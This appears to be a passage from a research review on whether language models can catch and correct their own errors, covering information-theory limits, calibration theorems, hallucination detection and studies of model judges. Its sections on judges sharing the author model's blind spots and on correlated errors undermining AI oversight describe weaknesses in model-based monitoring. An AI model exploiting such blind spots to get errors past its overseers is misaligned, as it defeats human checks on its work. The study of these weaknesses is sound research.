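It is also unclear whether this is introspection. The signal appears once the answer is complete, and Kumaran and colleagues compare it to recognising that a name is wrong after failing to recall the right one. The model could be quickly checking the text using knowledge it hadn't used when it answered. Gemma was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers that it hadn't written than at rejecting its own, so the check doesn't seem to depend on access to how it produced the answer. A comparison with a nearly identical model that reads the same answers is still missing. If that model catches the same errors, the original model is checking its work in a way that any equally knowledgeable reader could.

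## Is failure to self-correct a barrier of principle or a fixable gap?

Failure to self-correct is mostly a gap that training can narrow, but reflection has limits. A model can't work out a person's birthday if neither its training nor its input contained any clue to it. It also can't measure how accurate it is in a new field unless somebody checks some of its answers. Both limits apply to people as well.

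### Rereading brings in no new facts

When a model reviews its own answer, it has only its weights and the text in front of it to work with. A theorem called the data processing inequality turns this into an argument against self-correction. If W is the world, X is the data a model has about it, and Y is anything the model computes from X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Calculation can lose information about the world but can't add any. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If it had never seen the right one, a fourth attempt after an hour's thought would still be a guess.

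The limit is looser than it sounds, because X covers everything in the weights, not just the answer under review. A model may have stored a fact that it failed to use the first time. Gemma 3 27B, for example, corrected some of its trivia answers on review without outside help. A model can also infer some facts from others, such as the rough date of a battle from the reign of the king who died in it.

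The argument that self-correction requires new information fails for deduction. Suppose a model states that 8,051 is prime. It can find the error by calculation, without any more facts. If it divides 8,051 by the primes in order, it will find a factor on the 23rd try, because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain why this doesn't break the inequality. Classical information theory describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see the factors of 8,051 at once and learn nothing from the division. A reasoner with limited time does learn something useful. Mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms in this way, and the program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules.

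More computation doesn't always help, though. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates by a simple rule. With one rule the models soon predicted the result perfectly, with another they made no progress, and with a third they kept improving as the researchers added computing power. All three rules are deterministic and equally short. A model reviewing its answer can therefore miss an error because the search is too long, even when the question contains everything needed to find it.

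A more capable reviewer does little to make up for missing information when checking facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information. A judge model that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

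The researchers, at the company Hosho, then compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten. Each judge's score was the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing would give 0.5. The best judge without the source material scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

### A judge with the author's blind spots

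Another argument for a barrier is that a model judges its work with the same knowledge and habits that produced the mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. Models judged solutions that they had written themselves, solutions from models in the same family (such as a larger version) and solutions from unrelated models. The main measure was

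verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and a judge accepts 54 of those right answers. If the judge also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong answers, 77% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 17 points over the model's original 60%. A judge that shares the model's blind spots might accept 32 of the wrong answers. Then only 63% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 3 points.

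Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of unrelated models. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or related models had written. Models more readily accepted mistakes from models whose solutions resembled their own. Post-training raised Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35.4 points but reduced their gains from checking their own solutions.

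Shared blind spots are only one explanation for these results. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. The remaining errors are also likely to be on the hardest questions, where any judge would struggle. The comparison with unrelated models doesn't hold difficulty fixed, so it can't separate a judge's bias towards its own reasoning from these effects.

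A newer study found much less benefit in choosing an unrelated judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 4% of false claims get past both. A correlation of 0.36, the average within a family in one set of tests, raises this to 9.8%. At 0.26, the average across families, it is 8.2%. Using an unrelated model therefore helps, but it removes only a small part of the problem.

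The measured figures were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. A second way of reading the models' verdicts gave 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so the benefit disappeared. Both methods probed the models' internal activity with reasoning switched off. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's written answers, as in the study by Lu and colleagues, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

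Shared errors could become more of a problem as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

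But a blind spot is rarely total. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model chose between an answer revised with a user's feedback and one revised without it. It preferred the answer with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have made the improvement by itself, and 72.2% where it could not, compared with 50% for guessing. Training can also shrink blind spots, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in Tsui's experiment. And people tend to favour solutions that resemble their own, so the barrier isn't unique to machines.

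### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that self-checking must fail. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) asks whether a model could measure its own calibration without an answer key.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about the law of an unfamiliar country, each with 90% confidence. In one possible world 900 of the answers are right, and in another only 500 are. The model's answers, confidence and reasoning depend on the questions and its weights, so they are the same in both worlds. Any method that uses only these to estimate the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy must therefore give the same estimate in both. The true gap is 0 points in one world and 40 in the other, so an estimate of 20 would be off by 20 points in either, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them.

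The proof covers repeated sampling, a second model acting as judge, and any other signal derived from the model. Wang puts the worst-case error at 50 points or more. (This is slightly too high in general. A model that is always 90% confident can be overconfident by at most 90 points, which gives a worst case of 45.)

The result depends on both worlds being possible. The number 8,051 is not prime in any possible world, so a model that can do the division can produce that part of the answer key itself. Contradictions also rule out some worlds. If a model agrees both that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72, one of those answers must be wrong, and seeing this requires no arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs like this to detect errors that two models shared. On three of their tests, typically between 8% and 37% of the answers two models agreed on were false, and contradictions alone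 proved that at least 2% to 11% were. The method misses errors when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two verdicts are consistent.

The theorem also concerns the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, and it doesn't rule out spotting individual errors. In Wang's own tests on a large set of exam questions, three models were more accurate when they were more confident, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. A model's confidence can therefore indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong, even when it's unclear whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The paper's conclusion that self-reported hallucination rates carry no information is too strong as a description of practice, because it follows from the worst case.

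A doctor who never finds out what happened to her patients is in the same position. She may know which diagnoses she is least sure of, but she can't tell from her confidence alone whether she is overconfident.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn to tell if a model ever states a falsehood. The detector has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the set of all true statements. It sees true statements one at a time, eventually all of them, and can check whether the model would make any given statement. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out which candidate set is the true one. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied that problem decades earlier, and few lists meet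 Angluin's conditions for solving it.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose the true statements are the whole numbers, either up to some unknown limit or without end, and the model asserts every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 over and over. The limit might be 1, so the detector must at some point declare that the model makes errors. The adversary then adds 2, waits for the same verdict, adds 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number appears, which means that there was no limit and the model was right all along. Yet the detector has accused it again and again. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the multiples of an unknown number, but that case is solvable. The smallest number shown so far eventually identifies the set.)

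Karbasi and colleagues prove, however, that detection succeeds for every such list if the detector has labelled examples of both true and false statements. If it is told that 1,001 is false, for example, it can check whether the model asserts 1,001, and an assertion would prove an error.

Their setting gives the detector unlimited time and computing power, and every example it sees is correctly labelled. But it must succeed for every candidate set and every order of examples, and one false statement anywhere counts as hallucination. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches 95% of false statements, which would be very useful. The positive result is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't give the number of labelled errors needed, and the detector has no way to determine when its verdict has become final.

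Developers now train models on errors as well as correct examples, since reinforcement learning marks some answers as wrong and ordinary text contains many corrections. The theorem is therefore a good argument for including labelled errors in training, but not evidence that today's models can't detect hallucinations. It would apply equally to a person who saw only true statements and had no other clue.

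### Why checking one answer can be easier than producing it

Auditing everything a system might say is very hard, but checking a single answer is often easier than finding it, a difference called the generation-verification gap. Checking a finished Sudoku means confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, while solving a hard one can mean trying and abandoning many partial solutions. Finding the factors of 8,051 by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. Lu and colleagues found that judges helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with questions about specialist or everyday knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

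A model can even learn to check answers without learning to produce them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise routes that visit every point on a map of connected points once and return to the start. On new maps, the model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but none of the routes it produced was valid. Razin and colleagues also prove that learning to judge answers doesn't require becoming much better at producing them.

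This counts against the idea that a model can judge solutions only as well as it can produce them. It also shows why good judgement isn't enough for self-correction, since a model that can reject every bad route but never propose a good one can detect its failures without being able to fix them.

Models can also show a gap between recognising a fact and recalling it, much as a person may recognise a name they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. With further training, both abilities improved and the gap mostly closed, though it never closed in one small model.

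The gap opened again when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. When they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a model would approve the outdated answer if it reviewed it. The new training text had never stated that the old fact was no longer true.

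Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for only half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. But it accepted the right score 80% of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice proposes the right score and Bob proposes a wrong one. If the two judgements are independent, the model would accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's about 2% of the time.

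The gap had closed for share prices from recent years, which many sources record, but it never fully closed for winning lottery numbers, which few sources repeat. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap to training data and methods rather than to a fundamental limit of the technology.

These results suggest that reviewing helps most with half-learned facts, because a model rarely gets well-learned facts wrong and can't recognise facts it never learned. But even for half-learned facts, Alice had to supply the right score. A model working alone would first have to come up with the score itself, perhaps by writing several candidate answers and checking each one, which the study didn't test.

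### What can mend each kind of error

| Error | Reflection | Training | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in a derivation | Often, if the steps are easy to check | Yes | Yes, for example from a calculator or proof checker |
| A fact the model never learned | No, unless other facts imply it | Yes, if the training includes the fact | Yes |
| Miscalibration in a new field | No | Yes, with checked answers from that field | Yes, if it includes checked answers |
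| An unnoticed assumption | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, if it exposes the assumption |

Slips in a derivation are the clearest case of a fixable gap. In Stav and colleagues' logic task, where solutions are easy to check, a review removed an average of 66% of the models' errors. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. Reinforcement learning has already made models better at revising their work, and none of the arguments above implies that this improvement must stop below human level. Any reasoner with a fixed amount of time will still fail on very long derivations.

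A model that never learned a fact needs a source for it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested two models on questions with and without relevant material. The material raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 32% to 93% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 45% to 95%. With irrelevant material, accuracy fell to about 20% for both models, so retrieving the wrong material can be worse than retrieving none. Training can also teach a model to decline questions whose answers it never learned, which prevents false statements but doesn't supply the answers.

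Correcting a model's miscalibration in a new field requires checked answers, but a rough correction needs few. If a model reports 90% confidence and an expert finds that 60 of 100 answers are right, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model is clearly overconfident. A precise correction needs many more answers. Wang estimates that even a test with 14,042 questions can't reliably detect calibration gaps smaller than two or three points. Without any checked answers, a model can still sensibly lower its confidence when it detects an unfamiliar subject, but it can't determine how far to lower it.

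Unnoticed assumptions are the hardest failures to classify. The model often has the fact it needs, so no theorem rules out self-correction, but if it checks its answer using the same reading of the question, the answer will still seem reasonable. Training has helped, judging by the large rise in SimpleBench scores, but it can't cover every assumption in advance, and people miss some too.

Outside feedback has to come from a judge that can see what the model missed. In one of the Hosho experiments, a system revised its text using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements the text met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the system to revise raised the share to 87%, and giving it a list of the failures raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much as one that saw neither.

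A second model is also a weak safeguard when many models make the same assumption. In February's car wash test, most models never chose to drive, so they would probably have approved each other's advice to walk.
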